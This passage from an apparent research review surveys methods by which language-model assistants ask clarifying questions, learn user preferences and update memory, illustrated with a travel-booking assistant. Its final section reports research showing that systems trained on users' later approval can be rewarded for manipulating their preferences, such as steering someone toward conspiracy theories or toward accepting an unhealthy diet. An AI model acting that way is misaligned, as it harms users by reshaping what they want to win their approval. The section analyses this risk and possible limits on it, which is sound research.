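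The 2023 version reports that GATE's questions beat the written prompts in 6 of 10 settings on final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. In the version Li and colleagues published in 2025, open questions did significantly better than the alternatives for articles and email addresses, and about equally well for stealing bread. Part of this advantage was speed. After the full five minutes, questions were still generally ahead, but often not significantly, and Li and colleagues suggest that asking more questions may not be worthwhile after a point.

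Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. The prompt writers also overestimated how much of their preferences they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of their taste in articles at 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This is a good reason to ask questions, because people may not notice what they left out until a particular case reminds them of it.

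When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a newer model, GPT-4o, open questions still led for articles but fell behind for email addresses. They attribute this to noisy answers. One participant said no when asked whether an address should contain a period after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". But these answers don't conflict, since someone who thinks the period is optional can accept an address that has one. GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject the address, so it seems more likely that the model misread the first answer than that the participant's answers were noisy.

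GATE generates its questions only by prompting a language model. The researchers didn't train the model to ask good questions or give it an explicit measure of its own uncertainty, though they suggested adding such a measure in future work. Later methods have tried both training and uncertainty measures.

### Training on questions that led to good answers

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on its own best questions. They paired everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented personas. GPT-4 received both and wrote an ideal personalized answer. Mistral 7B received only the request but could ask another model playing the persona up to three questions.

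The researchers simulated ten conversations for each pair and kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable according to the original model. They fine-tuned the original model on the questions in these conversations, then repeated the process using the improved model to generate the conversations. After two rounds, GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original's 72% of the time. With two other models playing the persona, the best results were 65% and 62%.

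In two failed variants, the model learned to ask questions but answered badly. One, trained only on the questions, stopped answering and kept asking. The other, trained on the questions and GPT-4's ideal answers, learned to mention personal details that nobody had told it, because GPT-4 had access to the whole persona when it wrote those answers. The successful version was trained on the questions and on responses that the small model itself had written after them.

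Good questions also did little to help a model that hadn't learned to use the replies. When the original model was given conversations from the model trained for two rounds, its answers won 57% of comparisons. With conversations from the model trained for three rounds, they won only 50%.

The ideal answers also have a weakness, because training towards them rewards questions that turn up biographical details even when those details don't change the advice. For example, one persona was an astrophysicist who sails and receives mysterious letters. GPT-4's advice for her job interview compared unexpected questions to the letters and recommended a relaxing routine, since sailing calms her. For a travel assistant, a better target would be whether the woman would accept the booking.

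### Judging a reply by what happens next

Andukuri and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training on human preferences makes models less likely to ask follow-up questions. One possible reason is that raters usually judge a reply without seeing what it leads to.

Suppose ten people ask for a good hotel in Lyon, and six want a cheap one while four want a quiet one. The assistant can name a cheap hotel immediately or ask which matters more. If people judge only that reply, six prefer the direct answer and four prefer the question, so the assistant learns from the majority to guess. If they also see the next turn, they can see that asking gets all ten people the right hotel, while guessing works for only six. The six who want a cheap hotel lose only the time it takes to answer the question.

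Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, build this lookahead into the training data. They simulate the turn after each candidate reply and label as preferred the reply that leads to the better outcome. Models trained on these labels did better than models trained on judgements of single replies, and the labels also helped them decide when to ask. This resembles the regret model of Knox and colleagues, which scores a clip partly by what remains possible after it ends.

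*CollabLLM* (2025) also scores replies using simulated later turns, including in longer collaborations such as writing a document. In its user study, participants paused during the conversation to rate their three most recent exchanges with the writing assistant from 1 to 10. These ratings can show when a question helps or becomes a nuisance, which a single rating at the end can't.

A simulated next turn is only as realistic as the simulated person. If that person always gives a clear answer, even to questions the woman couldn't answer, the assistant will learn to ask her those questions.

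### Keeping track of the belief

A third approach uses an explicit probabilistic belief about the person's preferences, either to choose the questions or to train the language model. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used one to choose questions in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. In their system, OPEN, a language model proposes the features, a separate program chooses the comparison with the highest information gain, and the language model puts that comparison into everyday words. In studies with people, OPEN learned preferences better than existing methods that used only a language model or only the statistical part.

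In OPEN, a language model writes the list of features so the designer doesn't have to, but the questions still depend on that list. Andukuri and colleagues object that OPEN allows only comparisons over a fixed set of features. If the language model leaves quiet carriages off the list, the comparisons can't show whether the person cares about them. In the rail example, the open questions revealed the feature and the comparison then measured how much it mattered, so there is a case for using both kinds.

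The second option keeps the belief inside the language model and trains the model to update it properly. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's language model Gemma 2 performed no better as it received more information about a user. A learner that follows Bayes' rule should normally improve with more evidence.

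*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper by the same group, uses a flight recommendation task. Over several rounds, the assistant tries to pick the user's preferred flight from three and learns from her choices. The researchers built a Bayesian Assistant, a program that keeps a probability for every set of preferences the user might have. They then fine-tuned language models to mimic the predictions of this program, which *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) calls "an optimal Bayesian model".

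A model trained to imitate the Bayesian Assistant learns from recommendations that use only what the user has shown so far, though they are often wrong in the first rounds. The researchers know which flight the user really wants and could train the model on that instead, but the right answer depends on preferences she hasn't revealed yet. A model trained this way may learn to guess confidently without evidence, much as the small model in *STaR-GATE* learned to invent personal details.

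The training improved flight recommendations, and Qiu and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other domains, such as hotels and online shopping. The model carries over a better way of learning from choices, but it has no information about a new user's taste in hotels until she chooses some. The user in this task makes choices without being questioned, so the training teaches the model to interpret evidence but not to ask for it.

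In October 2026, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* re-examined these models on the flight task. It separates a model's belief about the user from the choice based on it. If the title's conclusion is right, the fine-tuned models choose sensibly given their beliefs, and their remaining mistakes come from the beliefs. A designer would then have to test the beliefs directly, for example by asking the model, after each of the woman's answers, how likely she is to choose each of several trains.

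The published scores don't show which of the three approaches is best, because each score comes from a different test. The 72% in *STaR-GATE* compares a small model with its own earlier version, as judged by another language model. The studies of OPEN used real people but a narrower kind of question. For the travel assistant, an explicit belief has a practical advantage because the woman or the designer can inspect and correct it.

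### Starting with broad questions

An open conversation can go wrong early if the model pursues the first answer in too much detail. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated user who asks for restaurants in Mumbai. The user avoids spicy food but says so only if asked about it.

GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, type of restaurant, and then dietary restrictions, so it learned about the spice on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from the region the user named, and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions on its fifth question. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with broad questions and needed three, while Mistral 7B began with particular dishes and needed four.

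The example comes from a benchmark in which each simulated user has one to three hidden preferences and the assistant may ask up to ten questions. After every answer, the assistant writes a full recommendation, and a judge checks whether it satisfies all the preferences. This table shows the range of success rates across the four models.

| Topic | One hidden preference | Three hidden preferences |
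|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants when travelling | 77–90% | 20–67% |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

The topic mattered at least as much as the model. The four models are small and date from before 2025, so current systems may well do better. But the scoring is generous in one respect, because a conversation counts as a success if any of up to ten recommendations passes, whereas the woman's assistant may get only one chance to book. GPT-4o, which served as the judge, followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations in a separate check.

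The benchmark also includes the game of Twenty Questions. In principle, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million objects. When told that the object was a fruit, Claude 3.5 Haiku identified it 90% of the time, but without that hint its success rate fell to 7%. For animals, its success rate fell only from 90% to 83% without the hint. Tsaknakis and colleagues attribute this small drop to the fact that most models opened with a broad question, such as whether the object is a living thing.

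In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask broad questions first. They started from complete profiles of people's taste in films, sorted the facts in each from general to specific, and had a large model write a question for each fact. They then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion left an incomplete profile and the question that would restore the missing fact. They trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to produce the question from the incomplete profile.

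In use, the model works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty profile and filling it in. It tended to ask first about genre and decade, then about directors and visual style, and finally about details such as special effects. The researchers let it ask a simulated user up to ten questions, then compared the rebuilt profile with the true one. They used ROUGE and BLEU, which measure overlap in wording and equal 1 for a perfect match. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

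These scores measure how much of a profile the model recovered, which may differ from how well it would recommend films. The training data also ordered questions from general to specific, so the experiment doesn't show that this order is best. It can make sense to ask early about a rare but decisive preference. For example, if the woman uses a wheelchair, the assistant needs to know that before it asks whether she likes old hotels.

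Telling a model to ask broadly may not be enough either. For the article domain, GATE prompted the model to favor breadth over depth. Li and colleagues also tried this with Mixtral, an openly available model. One participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

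### Preferences formed in answering

The same conversation shows how a question can create a preference that the learner then seems to discover. Mixtral asked whether the participant had ever looked into how such fiction might influence emergency shelters and food storage. The participant hadn't, but said it sounded interesting. A learner could record that as an interest in emergency shelters, though the participant may never have thought about them before and may just have been polite.

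Simulated users invent answers too. In the Mumbai example, GPT-4o played a user whose only preference was about spicy food. When Qwen asked which regions interested the user, GPT-4o named Maharashtra, and the next question was about dishes from there. Montazeralghaem and colleagues avoid this by instructing their simulated user to say it doesn't know when the profile contains no answer. A learner should make it just as easy for people to say they don't know or don't care.

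The wording can also push people towards an answer. Suppose 30% of travellers care about quiet carriages, and 95% of these say yes when asked. Among travellers who don't care, 20% say yes to "Does it matter to you whether the carriage is quiet?", but 60% say yes to "Wouldn't you prefer a nice quiet carriage?" After a yes to the neutral question, the probability that a traveller cares is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.2}=0.67.$$

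After a yes to the leading question, the learner should be only 40% sure, but a learner that ignores the question's wording will be 67% sure. Asking more leading questions will make it even more confident.

To check whether being questioned had changed people's preferences, Li and colleagues compared participants who had answered GPT-4's questions with participants who had written prompts. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test case. This is evidence against large shifts in one direction, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. The participants also judged the test cases straight after the conversation, so the result can't show whether an interest that someone first expressed in reply to a question would last a month.

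People's general statements can also be wrong even when the question isn't leading. One GATE participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Concrete choices help check such statements. In the rail example, the woman says that noise tired her, and her next answer supports this because she accepts a train three hours earlier to avoid it.

### Answers that the model doesn't use

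A model can ask the right question, get an honest answer and still recommend the wrong thing. Tsaknakis and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes in the question-answering task into four kinds. In the two most common, the model neglected or contradicted a preference it had already uncovered, or applied a preference only partly in its final recommendation. Models less often failed to uncover the preference at all.

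Showing the person a draft can help. In a variant of the benchmark's summarizing task, the assistant included a provisional summary with each question, and the simulated user could comment on the summary instead of answering. Success rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. Some of the gain came from the user volunteering preferences, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the draft. Tsaknakis and colleagues also doubt that real users would put in that much effort. But reading one itinerary before payment takes little effort, and it lets the woman catch a preference the assistant has forgotten.

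Keeping a written record of the conversation is another possible remedy, though its effect depends on the model. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that storing each question with its answer, instead of the answer alone, improved their trained model's results. The untrained model did worse with the fuller record. It stopped repeating questions, but its new ones weren't useful.

A designer can test whether a model uses a person's answers by changing them. Andukuri and colleagues gave the model a conversation with the wrong persona. The ideal response still became more probable over the rounds of training, but it stayed much less probable than after a conversation with the right persona. The gap between the two probabilities shows how much the model gained from information about that particular person. For the travel assistant, the designer could replace the woman's complaint about phone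 calls with one about early starts and see whether the assistant still books the 6:00.

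## Deciding when a question is worth asking, and keeping answers current

A travel assistant that asks good questions can still ask too many. Each question interrupts the woman, and each answer reveals something about her. The assistant therefore has to decide whether an answer would be useful enough to justify the interruption and the loss of privacy, and how long it can rely on that answer.

### What an answer is worth today

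Suppose that, just before a meeting, a user asks her assistant to book a train to Lyon. The assistant has narrowed the choice to two trains and is 90% sure that she would prefer the cheaper one to the quieter one. The right train is worth 1 point to her and the wrong one nothing. Booking the cheaper train without asking has an expected value of 0.9 points, and asking first would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.1. If the interruption would take away 0.15 points, the assistant should book without asking.

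Now suppose she is travelling to a job interview, and the right train is worth 10 points. The answer is then worth 1 point, so the assistant should ask, although it is as sure as before. A rule based on confidence or information gain would lead to the same decision on both trips, since the answer carries 0.47 bits in each.

The general formula for the value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)],$$

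where $y$ runs over the possible answers, $a$ over the possible actions, and $U(a)$ is how good an action is for the person. The first term is what the assistant can expect if it hears the answer before acting, and the second is what it can expect if it acts now. It should ask only if the difference exceeds the cost of the question.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation during a conversation. The model outputs a probability for each possible preference and proposes a few questions with fixed sets of answers. For each possible answer, it outputs new probabilities and calculates how much better its best action would become. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until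 the model's confidence passed a threshold, which a designer has to adjust for every task. Their method needs no threshold, but the designer still has to decide how much to penalize each question, and the model's stated probabilities may be wrong.

A benchmark can avoid relying on the model's own estimates. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each decision into an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate how much worse the plan could be if the assistant never learned a particular fact. Its tasks also include facts that don't change the plan.

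### Why one task is too few

Some answers help little with the current task but remain useful for years. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing it improves each relevant task by 0.05. If the preference is for an aisle seat, asking results in a net loss of 0.10 on any single booking, so an assistant that considers only the current booking never asks. Over three bookings the benefit would equal the penalty, and over four it would exceed it by 0.05.

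Wang and colleagues define the value of learning a missing preference $m$ after task $t$ as

$$V(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\Delta U_k(m)\right] - C(m),$$

where $\Delta U_k(m)$ is the improvement in task $k$ from knowing $m$, and $T$ is the last task. The cost $C(m)$ combines the person's effort with the risk of disclosing the information. She pays it once, while the improvements add up.

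Wang and colleagues prove that an assistant that values only the current task never acquires a preference if the gain from asking is below the cost at every task it reaches, however many tasks there are. Delaying the question until the user books a seat doesn't help, because the assistant still compares a gain of 0.05 with a cost of 0.15. If every relevant task gains equally, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of such tasks exceeds the cost divided by the gain, which is 3 in the example. Wang and colleagues call this an elementary consequence of the definitions. Its practical importance depends on how many preferences are like the one for an aisle seat.

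### Active Preference Acquisition

Their method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), estimates the formula in four steps.

1. A language model goes through a catalogue of attributes, such as seat preference and hotel budget, and picks up to ten that are missing from the person's profile and likely to be reused.
2. It estimates how often each of 16 kinds of task will recur.
3. The assistant's own planner solves three sample tasks of each kind with and without the missing answer. It averages the improvement over the answers the person might give.
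4. The method multiplies each improvement by the expected number of tasks and subtracts the effort and the disclosure risk. It then asks the question with the highest return per unit of effort, recalculates, and continues until no question is worth its cost or it has used up the effort allowed for that interaction.

For example, suppose 20 tasks remain and the model predicts that a quarter of them, or five, will be flights. Seats matter in two of the three sample flights, and knowing her preference improves each of those by 0.05. The answer is then worth $5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.05 = 0.167$, just above the 0.15 penalty for asking. If the model predicted four flights, the answer would be worth 0.133 and the assistant wouldn't ask.

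To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of simulated people. Each person has 27 attributes, about half of which are hidden at the start. The tasks cover travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work. A formula gives the exact value to the person of every choice, so the researchers could calculate what each unasked question would have been worth.

Of the valuable missing preferences within the assistant's asking limit, 34.4% were worth acquiring over 20 tasks only because they could be reused in later tasks. Over ten tasks, the share was 21.2%. An assistant that considered only the current task acquired 5.1% of these preferences over 20 tasks, while APA acquired 80.3%. Among the 120 people who had at least one such preference, APA's score after deductions was 0.263 higher (13.73 versus 13.46). The improvement is statistically significant but small, at about 2%.

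The next table gives the results for all 180 people over ten tasks.

| Method | Questions asked | Task score | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Ask what a language model thinks most important | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Value the current task only | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Planner that knows the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

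Asking about everything did worse than asking nothing, but this result depends on how much weight the researchers gave to effort. By their figures, asking about everything would have done better if effort had been given less than about a third of that weight. APA's lead over the current-task method in this table was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The last row better shows what remains to be solved. The all-knowing planner reached the same task score as asking about everything, with about two questions. Over 20 tasks it acquired only 44.9% of the preferences that depended on reuse, so APA's 80.3% partly reflects asking too much. The planner also never needed to ask about one of these preferences before the first task that used it. An assistant can therefore wait until the woman books a seat before asking about seats, as long as it counts her later bookings too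 when deciding whether to ask. Waiting also avoids a wasted question if she never books one.

APA did just as well when the researchers replaced its forecast of future tasks with the assumption that every kind of task was equally likely. They suggest that the benchmark's tasks may be too regular for a forecast to help, or that the small language model they used may forecast poorly.

The benchmark also makes the problem easier than it would be for a travel assistant. It provides a complete list of attributes, and its simulated people answer clearly or refuse. Nobody has a formula for how much the woman values a quiet carriage. She may also object to being asked about her diet while booking a train, even if the answer would be useful later. Wang and colleagues say that a deployed system should get consent for its questions and let people see, edit and delete the answers.

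### Asking, acting and correcting

Wang and colleagues also note that answers can go out of date, which their formula ignores. Suppose there is a 10% chance between one booking and the next that the woman switches from aisle to window seats for good. The stored answer then has a 100%, 90%, 81% and 73% chance of being right on the four bookings. If a wrong seat loses as much as a right one gains, the answer is worth

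$$0.05 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.62 + 0.46) = 0.144,$$

which no longer covers the cost of 0.15. If she corrects the assistant after the first wrong seat, and correcting it takes no effort, the chances on the last three bookings are 90%, 91% and 92%, because the corrected note stays right. The answer is then worth $0.05 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.82 + 0.84) = 0.17$, so asking pays again.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns from such corrections. In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent has nothing in memory, so it asks what that is and stores her answer, "Coke". The next day she is sleepy and it brings her a Coke, but she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she has switched to coffee.

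The agent repeats three steps. First, it searches its memory and asks a question if it finds nothing relevant. Then it acts on what it knows. Finally, if the result is wrong, the person says so, and a language model decides whether the comment contains a preference worth keeping. If a similar note exists, the model rewrites it. Otherwise, it adds a new one.

Liang and colleagues prove that questions and corrections prevent different mistakes. Suppose the person's preferences change at most $K$ times over $T$ tasks, and a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks are ambiguous given what the agent knows. If it asks $k$ questions on each of these, with $m$ equally likely answers to each question, and updates its memory after the first mistake following each change, its expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

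$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

Corrections limit the first term and questions shrink the second. Without corrections, mistakes can grow in proportion to $T$, because an agent that is confident in an old preference has no reason to ask about it. In the proof, the agent can ask only when a task is ambiguous. An assistant that occasionally asked again about something it thought it knew could also discover that a preference had changed, but each repeated question would take the woman some effort to answer.

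Their test has four phases. The agent first learns simulated people's preferences with feedback, then is tested on new situations without it. The researchers then change each person's preferences, let the agent learn again with feedback, and test it again without feedback. One version has 40 people asking a robot for objects at home or in an office, and the other has 20 people shopping online. This table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly in the two test phases.

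| Agent | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the robot that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory. Its old notes made it confident, so it stopped asking while it kept making mistakes. In the shopping test, the same kind of agent still did much better than one without memory, so outdated notes don't always do more harm than good.

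Adding questions to corrections barely changed the robot's final score. Questions helped more early on, when an agent with only corrections to learn from had to make mistakes first. Those mistakes matter more to a traveller than to someone who wants a drink, because she may spend a night in the wrong hotel before she can correct the assistant.

The simulated people also corrected mistakes more reliably than many real people would. If the woman changes a bad booking on the railway's website without telling the assistant, it can't learn from the correction.

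### A change of mind or an exception

After a correction or an unusual booking, the assistant has to decide how much of its memory to revise. Suppose the woman has always booked a quiet carriage and now books an ordinary one for a family trip. This booking may be an exception, she may have stopped caring about quiet, or she may want quiet only when she travels for work.

Before the booking, the assistant gives these explanations probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. It assumes she acts against her current preference 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities after each of three bookings.

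| Booking | Unchanged | No longer wants quiet | Wants quiet only for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trip, ordinary carriage | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Family trip, ordinary carriage | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Work trip, quiet carriage | 17% | 8% | 75% |

After two family trips, the assistant can be fairly sure that the old rule is wrong. More family trips wouldn't show which of the other two rules is right, but the work trip does. If she had booked an ordinary carriage for the work trip, the probability that she no longer wants quiet would have risen to 88%. The assistant could also have asked her after the second booking.

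The calculation treats the two family bookings as independent. If she booked an ordinary carriage both times because the quiet one was closed for repairs all summer, the assistant should count the two bookings as one exception.

*CAPTURE* (2026) distinguishes abrupt changes in preference, gradual changes that take three to five events to complete, and recurring switches between two earlier preferences. It treats preferences that hold in different contexts separately, since both remain valid. At the end of each session, participants reviewed every preference the system had extracted and labelled it genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. These labels provide a direct check on the system's interpretation, which a log of bookings can't provide.

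The memory also has to keep the information needed for such a decision. A note that she "likes quiet carriages" doesn't show whether the assistant learned this from twenty bookings or one remark. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each belief with its evidence, the situations it covers and its current status. Its example is a person who has repeatedly rejected one brand of wine and then asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents that received only fragments of the history ordered the wrong wine or none.

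Searching the history for similar text can make the problem worse. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user's changing tastes over 20 tasks. A memory that a language model repeatedly summarized did better than one that retrieved the passages most similar to each request, because the retrieval system could not give old passages less weight.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (June 2026) observed that benchmarks rewarded agents for following stored preferences, but none gave credit for correctly dropping one that no longer applied. *PersonaMem-v3* (August 2026) tests something close to this. The best system it tested, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, still used the outdated preference in 25.7% of cases. The paper also analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in records of real online activity and classed about 1% as short-lived bursts. The analysis covered only interests that had lasted,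 so it doesn't show that exceptions are rare in general.

### Revising a profile during a conversation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, train a model to make the decision explicitly. Their system, CORE, keeps a probability for each possible value of a preference. When the person says something relevant, it can commit the evidence to the profile, defer the decision or ignore the evidence. If it commits, it updates the probability $b(v)$ of each value $v$ by

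$$b_{\text{new}}(v) \propto b_{\text{old}}(v)\,e^{g\,\Delta(v)},$$

where $\Delta(v)$ measures how strongly the remark supports that value and $g$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the profile moves. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the woman wants a quiet carriage, and a remark favours the ordinary carriage by nine to one. At $g = 1$, the update works like Bayes' rule and her probability of wanting quiet falls to 31%. At $g = 0.5$ it falls to 57%, and if the system defers or ignores the remark, it stays at 80%.

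The researchers tested whether ambiguous remarks, conflicting evidence and social pressure would displace preferences a simulated person had already made clear. CORE recalled 80.8% of these preferences, compared with 71.9% for the strongest earlier method. It was more vulnerable when the pressure came before any preference was established, writing unsupported preferences into the profile in 20.9% of cases, up from 11.6%. In separate tests, it accepted explicit, lasting changes immediately and waited for confirmation of tentative ones.

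Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this caution may delay adaptation when someone expresses a real change only weakly. The delay could be long because CORE keeps no lasting record of deferred evidence. It can reconsider an earlier remark that is still in the conversation, but the woman's two family bookings might be months apart. If the assistant deferred each one and then forgot it, it would never combine them as evidence of a change.

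Another approach keeps a separate record for each timescale. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) represents each person by two lists of numbers, one that lasts across sessions and one that resets to zero at the start of each session. Together, the lists influence which stored preferences the assistant retrieves. Both lists move towards the preferences the assistant has just used if the person's next message contains words such as "thanks", and away from them if it contains words such as "redo".

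Hao and colleagues tested this on maths and programming tasks with 60 simulated people, each over 60 sessions. The table compares this method with two others.

| Method | Tasks completed | Sessions that ran out of turns | Words or word parts the user had to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Written summary after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |

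The two lists didn't significantly increase the number of completed tasks compared with written summaries, but they did reduce the user's effort and the number of unfinished sessions. The evidence for fewer unfinished sessions is weak, because the study used one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would give a p-value above the usual 5% threshold. The study shows that memory can spare people from repeating themselves. But because preferences stayed the same for all 60 sessions, it doesn't test whether the lasting list would become accurate again after a preference really changed.

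### When the learner changes the preference

An assistant may also cause the changes it records. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that a system trained to satisfy people over time has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries leads to more satisfaction than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up content with her unhealthy diet, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

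Their model lets the person's preferences $\theta_t$ change at every step, partly in response to the system's actions. A system that tries to please her at each moment maximizes

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $R_{\theta_t}$ is the reward function she has at step $t$. The sum gives full credit for satisfying preferences that the system itself produced.

In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first one scores -100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. Doing nothing scores zero. Showing him the theories breaks even over two steps and gains 100 points over three. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, influencing the person becomes the best plan over a long enough horizon if their average reward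 after the change is higher than any average the system could achieve without it.

A short horizon removes that incentive but can create others. A system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets attention at first but later loses the person's trust. Continuing to serve the person's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing in them.

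The objection applies less directly to the learners in this section than to systems trained on people's later approval. Wang and colleagues score their assistant against a fixed profile, so it can't raise its score by changing the person. Liang and colleagues' agent edits its notes after a correction but isn't trained to plan for fewer corrections. An incentive to change the person would appear if a company trained a travel assistant on months of real use to reduce complaints. The assistant could then learn to praise ordinary carriages until the woman stopped asking for quiet ones, and a memory that tracked her preferences accurately would record this as a success.

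Carroll and colleagues consider several ways to limit such influence and find a problem with each.

| Rule for the system | Problem |
|---|---|
| Serve the preferences the person would have developed without it | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Never alter how her preferences would have developed | It may have to do almost nothing |
| Look only one step ahead | It may still choose clickbait, and it can't plan |
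| Act only if every preference she could come to have favours the result over inaction | It may have to do nothing |

The first two rules require knowing how she would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe once she has used it for a year. The fourth rule avoids this problem and allows influence that is good by all her possible preferences. But suppose she dislikes night trains, then loves them after the assistant persuades her to try one. By her old preferences, every later night train is a loss, so the rule would forbid the suggestion, even though most people would probably allow a friend to make it.

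Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule can settle which preferences a system should serve, but note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. The travel assistant's designer could at least avoid rewarding it for changes in what the woman wants, and keep a dated record of her preferences that she can inspect. The assistant could point out that she used to pay for quiet carriages and ask whether she still wants them. Her answer would show whether the assistant had wrongly assumed a change. It might not reveal a change the assistant had caused, because she would answer with the preferences she has now.
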